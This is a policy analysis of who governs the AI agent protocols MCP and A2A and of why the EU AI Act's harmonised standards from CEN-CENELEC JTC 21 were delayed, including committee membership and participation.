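MCP recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. It follows an IETF convention in which "MUST" in capitals marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and human approval is a "SHOULD". The Model Context Protocol overview says more firmly that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but in lower case, which the convention does not treat as binding. An application that lets an agent delete files unattended can therefore still conform to MCP. The overview also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its safety principles.

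### A delegated task in A2A

A2A lets one agent hand work to another, often at a different company. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might request a price quote from a supplier's agent.

The purchasing agent first fetches the supplier's "agent card", which lists what the supplier's agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. An impostor could publish a false card, so the retailer needs to know who issued it. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists signature verification among that version's additions, which the project released in March 2026. A valid signature shows who issued the card, but the supplier's agent may still perform worse than the card claims.

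After logging in, the purchasing agent sends its request. The supplier's agent can then open a task, which has its own identifier and moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The purchasing agent can check the task's state, subscribe to updates or cancel it. The supplier's agent returns the finished quotation as an "artifact", the protocol's term for what a task produces.

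The retailer cannot see inside the supplier's agent during the exchange. According to an Agentic AI Foundation article, neither side gets access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This makes companies more willing to connect their agents, because they reveal few trade secrets, but it also limits oversight. If the supplier's agent used an outdated price list, the retailer would see only a completed task and a wrong price. An investigator would need the supplier's logs, which A2A does not give the retailer.

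### Why developers want working software first

Developers often discover problems by using a message format that nobody anticipated in a meeting. MCP's session design made large services hard to run, because operators had to send each client back to the same machine or share session records between machines. The July 2026 version removed sessions and marked three other core features for removal. If ISO or IEC had standardised the first version in 2024, companies might have had to keep supporting a design that its developers later abandoned.

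Industry protocols can also be developed faster. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the July specification was MCP's fifth and came about 20 months after the protocol's launch in November 2024. A standard that started at the same time and took the IEC's average of 32.9 months would appear in summer 2027. The comparison overstates MCP's advantage, since an IEC standard goes through national votes and is meant to last for years, but agents were in commercial use well before a committee could have finished.

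MCP's maintainers have also linked approval to testing. They locked the draft of the July version on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to try it with real workloads. A proposed protocol change now becomes final only after the project's test suite includes a matching test. On release day, the four main software kits for building MCP products supported the new version. By contrast, a CEN enquiry mostly collects written comments.

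Both protocols are free to read and use, like IETF and W3C standards, which makes it easier for small firms to adopt them. Anthropic puts downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of 2026. That figure overstates the number of users, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Support for the protocols from direct competitors is better evidence of adoption. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built A2A into their cloud services.

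Formal standards can still come later. Browsers and web servers used HTTP, the web's basic protocol, for several years before the IETF published a standards-track version in 1997. A new EU regulation proposed in October 2026 might give specifications from outside the three recognised European standards bodies a similar route into EU law.

Early adoption is risky, though, because companies build products on designs that may change. When Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025, a commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) objected that it "has not yet proven its robustness as a mature and stable project". The July redesign partly supports this objection, since it broke compatibility with existing software. Until then, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning, according to an Agentic AI Foundation comparison of the two versions. The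 maintainers now promise to announce removals at least twelve months in advance.

### Who governs and pays for the protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation has governed MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. It began with three projects: Anthropic's MCP, OpenAI's AGENTS.md (a format for giving instructions to coding agents), and goose (an agent framework from the payments company Block) (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By October 2026 it had ten, including new ones from Alibaba and Hugging Face (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

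The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its fees, which are lower for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Yearly fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | Guaranteed seat on the governing board; limited to eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominations for an elected seat on the board that Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, depending on staff | Working groups and nominations to committees |
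| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | Participation without a vote or board seat |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them American. All the Platinum places are taken, so no other company can currently buy a guaranteed seat. At list prices, the Platinum members together pay $2.8 million a year, and the at least 26 Gold members the foundation has named would pay another $5.2 million. The total, $8 million, is not far below the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. The $8 million excludes any Silver fees and the salaries of the engineers who maintain the protocols. Those salaries are probably the larger cost, as they are at IEC and DIN.

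David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the AAIF board, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (February 2026) that each Platinum member supplies one member of the technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The board also created seven working groups, on subjects including identity and trust, security and privacy, and traceability. Any member may join these groups, but Platinum and Gold members chair them.

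Nalley credits the foundation's neutrality with helping OpenAI and Anthropic agree on MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. The two companies released it in January 2026, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. MCP Apps is a good example of rivals agreeing on a format, but it is weak evidence that the foundation's neutrality helped, because the extension built on earlier projects and appeared only seven weeks after the foundation began.

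### What formal bodies and NIST have produced

Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, but when they stopped updating their survey in October 2025, they had found none from a standards body for communication between AI systems. In December 2025, Ecma International, an industry standards body in Geneva, approved a set of standards for messages between agents called the Natural Language Interaction Protocol. However, MCP and A2A, the protocols in widest use, have not become standards of ISO, IEC, ITU, the IETF or W3C.

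The IETF and W3C have nevertheless contributed a good deal through standards they wrote for other purposes. Both agent protocols use the IETF's OAuth, which lets one application act on a user's account at another. MCP also uses a W3C format that links the records of a request as it passes through several systems. A newer W3C project, WebMCP, would let web pages offer tools to agents. The developer site OrchestKit lists it as a community draft from February 2026. Such drafts come from open discussion groups and are not W3C standards. ITU does not appear to have issued a competing agent protocol by December 2026.

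NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. A month later, most of NIST's work on agents was still preparatory. It had received about 400 replies to a call for information on agent security and held a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools, but it had yet to publish its security guidelines for agents. CAISI had gone further on testing. It had built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to test whether attackers could take control of an agent. It had also published improved code that protocol developers can use for such tests.

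By October 2026 NIST, the US government's main standards agency, had joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate, which does not give it a vote. This fits its usual practice of letting private bodies write standards, but it gives NIST less influence over the final wording than the eight companies that fill the technical committee.

### Security that arrives late

Critics say developers who release a protocol early tend to add security after people depend on it. According to the security company Akamai, MCP began as a tool for one user on one computer. Companies now use it to connect agents to customer records and payment systems, often across the internet.

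One documented weakness in MCP involved logins. A client may deal with many servers that use different login services, and if it confuses two of these services, it may send one a secret meant for the other. To prevent this, each login service can name itself in its reply, and the client can check the name. The IETF published this remedy in March 2022, more than two years before MCP existed, but MCP's maintainers made the check compulsory only in July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes. Login services are still only advised to send their names. Clients do not yet have to reject a reply without one, though the maintainers expect to require this in a future version.

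This case supports the critics, because security specialists at a formal body had already solved the problem. The remedy also matters more for MCP than for most software. Nalley points out that developers normally register an application with a service in advance, whereas MCP lets clients and servers connect with no prior relationship. However, once the maintainers agreed on the change, they could add it to the main software kits the day they published the specification. A formal standard might have included the check from the start, but companies might have waited years for it or used something less secure in the meantime.

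New features can also bring new weaknesses. Akamai found that the July version removed several major risks, such as session hijacking, but that its interactive displays and long-running tasks gave attackers other opportunities. Akamai sells security products and is a Gold member of the foundation, so it has an interest both in finding risks and in the protocol's success. Its concern is still plausible, because applications have to secure each new display or background task.

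### Sponsors and members without a vote

Another objection is that a few sponsors control the foundation. They hold most of the known board seats and every place on the technical committee, and they also sell many of the products that use the protocols. They could admit projects that suit their cloud services and reject rivals' projects. The foundation has admitted projects from Alibaba and Hugging Face, neither of which is a Platinum member. This is some evidence against the objection, but it covers only a year.

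The sponsors' control also has limits. The foundation's board does not write MCP or A2A, whose maintainers consider technical proposals in public. The technical committee records its meetings for anyone to watch, so it is more open than JTC 21, whose working papers are confidential. If the sponsors damaged a protocol, other developers could legally copy it and continue on their own, although the copy would be of little use unless the large cloud companies and AI developers supported it too.

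Civil society groups have less influence. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, joined as an Associate in 2026, as did the US Army (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*). Associates can take part in working groups but cannot vote. The consumer group ANEC has a similar position in JTC 21, where national bodies vote instead of companies. A non-profit can pay for more rights, as the Gates Foundation did by becoming a Gold member (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but the Gold fee would use up roughly half of the average yearly EU grant of the trade union confederation ETUC.

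The lack of a vote matters more for permission and logging than for message formats. If an agent passes someone's medical records to the wrong company, that person may have no contract with any member of the foundation, and a member that sells agents may prefer that they stop for approval less often. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a similar concern about the EU AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on agents. They also note that the Act does not necessarily classify agents as high-risk, so its strictest product requirements, including the one on logging, will not apply to all of them.

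A formal body could address these gaps without replacing the protocols. It could write a short profile for agents that handle health data or payments. A profile selects and tightens parts of an existing specification, so this one could keep MCP's messages but require audit logs and approval of sensitive actions. Hospitals, banks and government departments could then require the profile in their contracts, and people outside the technology industry could concentrate on the few decisions that affect them most. The body would have to update the profile whenever MCP changed, which has happened about every five months.

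## Why Europe's AI standards were late

In July 2026, JTC 21 completed the first of the standards that the European Commission had requested for the AI Act. The Commission had wanted all of them by April 2025. JTC 21 is a useful case for studying what limits a standards body, because it was late despite having a legal mandate, some public money and plenty of participants.

### From the request to the first standard

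CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission issued its request in May 2023. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation in which the committee's secretariat explained the schedule to national governments. Some accounts give August 2025, but that date does not appear in the secretariat's timeline. Legislators did not publish the Act until July 2024, so JTC 21 had the final legal text for only the last nine months before the April deadline.

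The Commission's revised request of 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that month, so providers would have had no time to apply the standards even if JTC 21 had delivered them on time. In September 2025, the secretariat expected to deliver only the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management, progressed faster than the other standards. Its working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The public enquiry opened on 30 October, seven weeks after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and its citation gave it legal effect on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according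 to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

In early December 2026, EN 18286 still appeared to be the only requested standard with legal effect. The table below compares the plans for each subject in the December 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) with the latest recorded stage. Most of the latest stages come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July 2026. The list labels standards only as published or under development, so some drafts "under development" may already have been in public enquiry. The cybersecurity draft probably was, because iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a Slovenian edition dated 1 July.

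| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December | Under development, July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229) | One draft, entering enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Three separate drafts under development, July 2026 |
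| Accuracy and robustness | Enter enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Not on the July 2026 list |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Rewrite the draft by Christmas | Probably in enquiry, July 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Working draft by early 2026 | Enquiry open since October 2026 |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Working draft by early 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Comments on a working draft until 17 December | Under development, July 2026 |
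| Language processing (ISO/IEC 23282) | Comments on a committee draft until 12 December | Under development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enter enquiry by February 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |

The Luxembourg list covers only major standards, so the missing entry does not prove that JTC 21 abandoned its work on accuracy and robustness. But the committee had reorganised that work. The second part of prEN 18229 covered accuracy and robustness in December 2025, but by July it covered transparency.

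### The measures of October 2025

To make up time, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new JTC 21 projects on 30 September 2025, except those directly linked to the Commission's request. The freeze was to last until the working groups had dealt with the comments from the public enquiries on the requested standards.

On 14–16 October the Boards went further and allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if it had won enough support at public enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

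Both measures reduced the influence of people outside the small group. A working group normally writes its own draft, but under this plan it would receive a nearly finished one "for information and final comments". If a draft skipped the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC would leave the enquiry comments for the next version. For example, a national body might support the bias standard but point out that one of its tests misses discrimination against older workers. CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with the faulty test. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers could rely on that test until the revision was ready.

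ETUC reported that some experts in JTC 21's working groups had raised concerns about the Boards' decisions, but it did not say what they were. According to ETUC, the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took these concerns into account. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said the Boards had consulted the Annex III organisations. It added that the working groups would see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

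This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, since a few people can usually produce a coherent text faster than a full committee. It is a weaker defence of skipping the vote, because anyone could still comment but the comments would not improve the standard before it took effect.

JTC 21 put EN 18286 to a formal vote instead of using the shortcut. Skipping the vote would have saved about eight weeks, roughly a twentieth of the 41 months between the request and the citation. The package as a whole missed its target because the bias draft entered a twelve-week enquiry only in October 2026, too late to be ready by the end of the year. Some drafts might have been even later without the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC will apply a milder version of it to all their standards from early 2027.

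### The postponement of the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were in place. This would have given firms that disliked the rules a strong reason to delay the standards. The final law weakens that incentive by setting fixed dates instead. However, firms have now seen legislators postpone duties after standards ran late.

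The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates. High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, must now comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). High-risk AI built into regulated products must comply from August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), a year later than before.

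In the regulation's preamble, legislators partly blamed the delayed standards for the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies. They also blamed member states for being slow to set up their authorities and their systems for assessing compliance. JTC 21 is therefore at most partly responsible for the postponement, and legislators might have delayed some duties even if the standards had been ready.

### An unrealistic timetable

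The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, from May 2023 to April 2025, to write the AI standards. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says a European standard takes six years on average, about three times as long, so the AI deadline looks too short.

However, the two figures almost certainly measure different periods. BusinessEurope quotes a very similar average, 5.9 years, which includes the Commission's own stages before and after the drafting. The 23 months covered only the drafting, which takes 3.1 years on average, so the deadline was still about 40% shorter than average.

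EN 18286 took about 3.1 years from the request to its adoption, so by this measure JTC 21 wrote its first standard at the normal speed. The Commission then took three months to cite it, instead of the usual year.

At the average speed, all the requested standards would have arrived around June 2026, 14 months after the original deadline. A standard still unfinished in early December 2026 was about 19 months late, so the short timetable accounts for nearly three quarters of its delay so far. That share will fall if the standard takes longer.

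The average may even understate how long JTC 21 needed. It probably includes revisions of existing standards, which should be quicker to write than new ones, and the law behind JTC 21's work kept changing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the Council had made several changes to the Commission's 2021 proposal. According to the revised European Commission request, the Commission had also announced in its 2024 work programme that it intended to revise the request, so JTC 21 was working on instructions that it knew would change.

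About 42 weeks passed between the Act's publication and the original deadline. A public enquiry and a formal vote normally take 20 weeks. That would have left JTC 21 about 22 weeks to match its drafts on ten subjects to the final law and deal with every comment, which few committees could have done.

JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when the request arrived. It could use that time to agree on terms and study international standards, but not to settle how to meet legal requirements that were still being negotiated.

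### Too few skilled experts

At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Two months earlier, the committee's secretariat had given governments different reasons: the standards were highly complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards.

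These accounts are compatible, since a committee can have many members and still lack the right ones. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting. Around the same time, the datasets project team was asking for more contributions, and the conformity assessment project had to relaunch its editorial team.

The cybersecurity draft shows why it is hard to tell which skills were missing. By November 2025 its working group had aligned the text with the work of other groups and sent it to the Commission for a preview. A month later the drafting team was rewriting it comprehensively, because the Commission had found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard. Security engineers can write a sound technical document that fails these conditions, for example because it does not show clearly which clause satisfies which article of the Act. If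 that happened here, the group needed people who understood EU product law more than it needed better engineers.

Training also came late. In December 2025, eight months after the original deadline for the standards, France's national standards body AFNOR was still asking JTC 21 members what its EU-funded course for newcomers should cover. In September, the secretariat had asked national bodies to support their new experts and send better comments.

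Comparing JTC 21's projects helps to separate expertise from the other causes of delay. All had the same deadline and procedures, but EN 18286, the quality management standard, was finished well before the others. It was probably easier to write because companies have run quality management systems for decades, and because the drafters could build on ISO/IEC 42001 even though the Commission had rejected it as a substitute. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) also points out that the standard applies to every sector, so the drafters did not need separate tests for medical scanners and hiring tools. The standards on bias, datasets and robustness depend much more on measurement methods that researchers are still developing.

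The risk management standard fits this explanation less well. The same working group wrote it, and companies have long experience of managing risk too, but in December 2025 the group was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text and clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. The delay seems to come more from disagreement than from ignorance, though disagreements may last longer when many participants are new to the process.

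Each side's explanation also suits its own interests. The Commission blames a shortage of experts, which draws attention away from its short deadline and revised request. CEN and CENELEC cite complexity and the need for consensus, which shifts the focus from how they managed the work, including how late they helped newcomers. The comparison between projects suggests that the Commission was right about a shortage of expertise, but that the shortage included drafting skill and legal knowledge as well as technical knowledge.

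### Slow procedure

EN 18286 gives a fairly clear measure of how much time the formal steps take.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the request to the working group's agreement | 29 months |
| Waiting for the enquiry to open | 2 weeks |
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks |
| Handling comments and the formal vote | 20 weeks |
| From the end of the vote to adoption | 1 month |
| From adoption to citation | 3 months |

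The steps after the working group agreed on EN 18286 took a year. Even if CEN and CENELEC had dropped them all, the standard would still have arrived in October 2025, more than five months after the deadline. Slow formal procedure therefore cannot explain why JTC 21 missed the original date, though it did lengthen the delay.

Some of that year was also useful. The enquiry let people outside the committee find mistakes, and the Commission's check protected providers from relying on a standard that did not match the law. Cutting the wait before the enquiry would have done less harm than cutting either step, but would have saved only two weeks.

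Procedure probably took more time during drafting, when the working groups were looking for consensus. At an assumed ten minutes each, 400 requests for reconsideration would take a group about 67 hours, or 33 weekly two-hour meetings. A group can settle similar requests together, but even if that halved the number of meetings, one round of requests would take about four months.

JTC 21 has tried to limit delays. Its November 2025 calendar sets strict time limits for resolving comments, and the working group postponed a separate catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main risk standard sooner. The Commission promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry instead of waiting for the finished text. The Commission's previous review of all the drafts took place in February 2025, only two months before the original deadline, so JTC 21 had little time to correct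 the problems that officials found. Earlier checks should save more time than a shorter vote, because a draft that fails after its enquiry may need a second enquiry.

### Too little money

Neither the Commission nor the secretariat named money as a main cause of the delay, but trade unions place more weight on it. In a presentation to committee officers, ETUC (2026) said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. This is good evidence about who can join, but it does not show that more money would have produced the standards sooner.

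More money could have paid existing contributors to spend more time on the standards. An expert who gives five hours a week needs most of a year to do what a full-time editor does in six weeks. Hiring two full-time editors for each of the six most delayed drafts would have cost CEN and CENELEC €1.44 million a year, at the €75 an hour used earlier and 1,600 hours a year per editor. That is about a quarter of the €5.83 million in action grants that the EU committed to CEN and CENELEC for all fields in 2025.

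The sum is small beside the cost of postponing a major law, so total funding was probably not the main limit. More likely, too little of it went to full-time drafting early on. In September 2025, after the first deadline had passed, the secretariat reported that it and CEN-CENELEC had allocated more resources to speed up the work.

Paid editors could have kept the conformity assessment draft moving and turned contributors' comments into clean text. But they could not have settled disputes about the scope of the risk standard, and they would still have had to wait for the final law. Skilled editors might also have been hard to find, because companies need people who know both AI and EU product law for their own compliance work.

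### What the delay cost

People affected by high-risk AI must wait longer for the Act's protection. A bank that uses AI to assess 10,000 credit applications a day, for example, will process almost five million during the 16-month postponement without having to meet the Act's requirements on logging, data quality or human oversight. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to those decisions, and the Act's bans on certain practices are in force. Since August 2026, providers have also had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

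The delay gave firms more time but less certainty. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Providers that had prepared for August had already spent money on their own interpretation of the rules, and may have to redo some of the work when the standards appear. Competitors that did nothing avoided that expense, so more firms may wait next time.

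JTC 21 tried to reduce the uncertainty with a technical report for companies on what the coming standards were likely to contain. It expected to open the enquiry on the report in early 2026, but the report was still under development in July, according to the Luxembourg list. By then companies could read EN 18286 itself, though it contains little about how to test a system for bias or accuracy. The amending regulation offers all small and medium-sized firms a simplified form of quality management, so some of them may not need everything in EN 18286, the only standard that is ready.

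The delay will also affect later standards. Legislators want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and other product laws, such as those on medical devices or machinery. These standards are supposed to build on the AI standards that the Commission has cited, of which there is only one so far. Many of the same experts will probably have to write them, and the duties for such products start in August 2028.

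Even the new date of December 2027 leaves little time. EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that speed, the Commission would cite the bias standard in autumn 2027, about two months before providers have to comply. If a draft enters its enquiry after mid-December 2026 and moves no faster than EN 18286 did, providers will again have to comply before the standard is cited.

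## Who takes part and whether it changes the standards

JTC 21 lacked experts with the right skills, but its critics care at least as much about who employs the experts it has. Of two counts from early 2025, one suggests that industry has a majority and the other suggests that it doesn't. Even an exact count wouldn't show whether a different membership would write a different standard.

### Two counts of the same committee

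Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom others described as members and a few names from conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks, 13 worked for civil society groups, and the other 29 fell outside these groups.

JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent a questionnaire in March 2025. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible members and observers replied, but warns that the respondents may not be representative. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

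How consultants are classified could explain the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, but a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire could reasonably choose "independent". If seven of the 24 consultants did so, and the 29 unclassified people also counted as non-industry, companies and consultancies would make up just under half of the 143. Neither label is very informative, since a consultant may work for a software company one month and a hospital the next. "Civil society" can also include business interests, as when ETUC applies the term to SBS, which represents small firms.

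The two methods probably also had opposite biases. The online search may have found too many consultants, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions JTC 21 online. People who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. If 74 of the 146 respondents, a bare majority, came from outside industry, the share among all 195 people could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on the 49 who did not reply.

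The European Commission has taken both positions. In January 2025, when it had no official figures, it wrote that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it cited the survey. Industry probably supplies about half the members.

The largest technology companies do not appear to form a majority in either count. More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most European firms had one.

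Regular official figures on participation would make this kind of investigation unnecessary. W3C's *Diversity report 2025* (2025) continues an annual series, begun in 2018, on the gender and geography of its governing groups. JTC 21 would also need to record participants' employers, and to include its working groups, where the standards are drafted.

### Hours and national votes

A head count does not distinguish people who draft every week from people who only read the minutes. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and "maximum five" wrote standards. With so few people writing, one more drafter from a company or charity could affect the standards more than ten more participants who don't draft.

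Large companies find it easier to supply those drafters. For the doctoral law thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money for the work, and many were frustrated. To illustrate with invented hours, if 70 of the survey's 146 respondents came from industry and gave six hours a week each, while the other 76 gave three, industry would supply 48% of the people but 65% of the hours. The inclusiveness group did ask members how much time they spent, and breaking those answers down by type of employer would be more useful than another head count.

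National standards bodies cast the formal votes and take their positions from their own AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three countries that publish their committee members and found that industry had a majority in each.

| National AI committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |
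| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 members | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

Most countries do not publish such lists, so these committees may be unusual. But they suggest that even if JTC 21 is balanced, industry could be stronger among those who vote on its drafts.

Company employees also lead some delegations. As of January 2025, Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, not the employer's, but can choose when to ask a question and how firmly to object. Experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that these choices have real influence.

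Businesses are divided over the result. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also report unequal participation and influence in standards committees, and worry that the standards will keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so the complaint comes from people in business as well as campaigners against corporate lobbying.

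### What makes it hard to take part

The cost of an expert's time is the best-known obstacle to taking part, but money alone would not remove the others. A member of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Other participants had worked on standards for twenty years and knew the rules by heart.

Newcomers have to learn two specialised vocabularies. A discrimination lawyer, for example, has to know how a "requirement" differs from a "recommendation" in a standard, because only requirements help a provider gain the presumption of conformity. Meanwhile, Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver quickly.

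Organisations with several people on a committee can also handle the volume of material more easily. In 2025 Working Group 2 received more than 1,300 comments on its draft for risk management and more than 1,100 on its draft for quality management, according to ETUC. Someone who spent two minutes on each comment would need 80 hours, or 16 weeks at five hours a week. Four people from one company could split the comments and finish in four weeks. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering her members' feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

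National standards bodies control much of the access to standards work. A multinational can join the body in every country where it has a branch, paying a fee each time, whereas a small firm usually joins only one. Many governments do little to guide outsiders. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) includes a survey in which eight of 14 member states had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standardisation. Only four had one for all three groups.

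The four Annex III organisations can join JTC 21 directly, but they depend on the national bodies for votes. ETUC told committee officers in January 2026 that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members. It can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but it rarely does and describes this right as having "limited teeth". ETUC reported in June 2025 that the consumer group ANEC had used money from a philanthropic fund to set up a task force of nine consumer specialists from eight countries, and had begun preparing them to join their national AI committees. If all nine join, 26 of the 34 national members will still have none of these specialists on their committees.

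### Posts held by public-interest groups

Observers in JTC 21 have no vote, but they have gained more responsibility than that suggests. SBS provides the convenor of Working Group 2, which writes the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus, and so has considerable power over the pace of work and which objections get more discussion. But a convenor who openly favoured one side would lose the group's trust.

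SBS's post is evidence that large technology companies do not hold every important position. It is weaker evidence that people affected by AI have influence, because small firms also sell AI systems. Like consumers, these firms benefit from clear rules that a large competitor cannot bend, but they may side with that competitor against an expensive test.

ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since 2023, and ANEC has more recently provided a co-chair. The group has proposed ways to widen participation, and in April 2025 it helped organise a workshop where civil society groups could question the editors of the risk management standard. Its main achievements are in access to the process, and it does not write the standards.

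Equinet, 5Rights and the non-profit ForHumanity, which are not among the four Annex III groups, attended the November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Staff from SaferAI, another non-profit, attended as members of their national delegations, which gave them a say in how those delegations voted.

### Evidence that participants changed a text

Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer federation BEUC, noted that AI standards had drawn more participation than usual, then asked, "But will it have an impact?" Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. They have an interest in thinking so, and they gave no example of a clause they had changed.

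The best-documented dispute over content concerned the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for quality management under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 also became editor of the European project. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. They eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and replace whatever did not fit the Act, which resulted in EN 18286.

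The companies therefore did not get what they reportedly wanted, even though one of their employees was the editor. But it is hard to credit public-interest groups with the change, because the Commission's rejection of the international standard would have led to the same result without them. SBS convened the working group, but that does not prove it brought about the decision.

A second dispute was over the definition of risk. The international definition covers risks to an organisation's own objectives. The same expert said this definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until the issue came up in JTC 21. The European draft on risk management now covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people.

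Vulnerable consumers are one of ANEC's main concerns, and an ANEC expert in JTC 21 spoke about them at a public webinar in December 2025. But Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups, so the drafters would have needed to address the subject even without ANEC. ANEC may have made the wording stronger or more practical, but the published summary of the draft does not show whether it did.

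Outsiders would need to see a draft, a public-interest group's comment on it and the next draft to show that the group changed a standard. JTC 21's confidentiality rules keep all three from the public. There is therefore little public evidence that these groups have changed AI standards, and there would be little even if their influence were large.

The effect of national votes is easier to see. Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on its draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, but the draft failed its public enquiry in January, missing both the country and population thresholds. National bodies and others submitted 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London on disputed replies. Because the draft failed, the standard also could not skip the formal vote.

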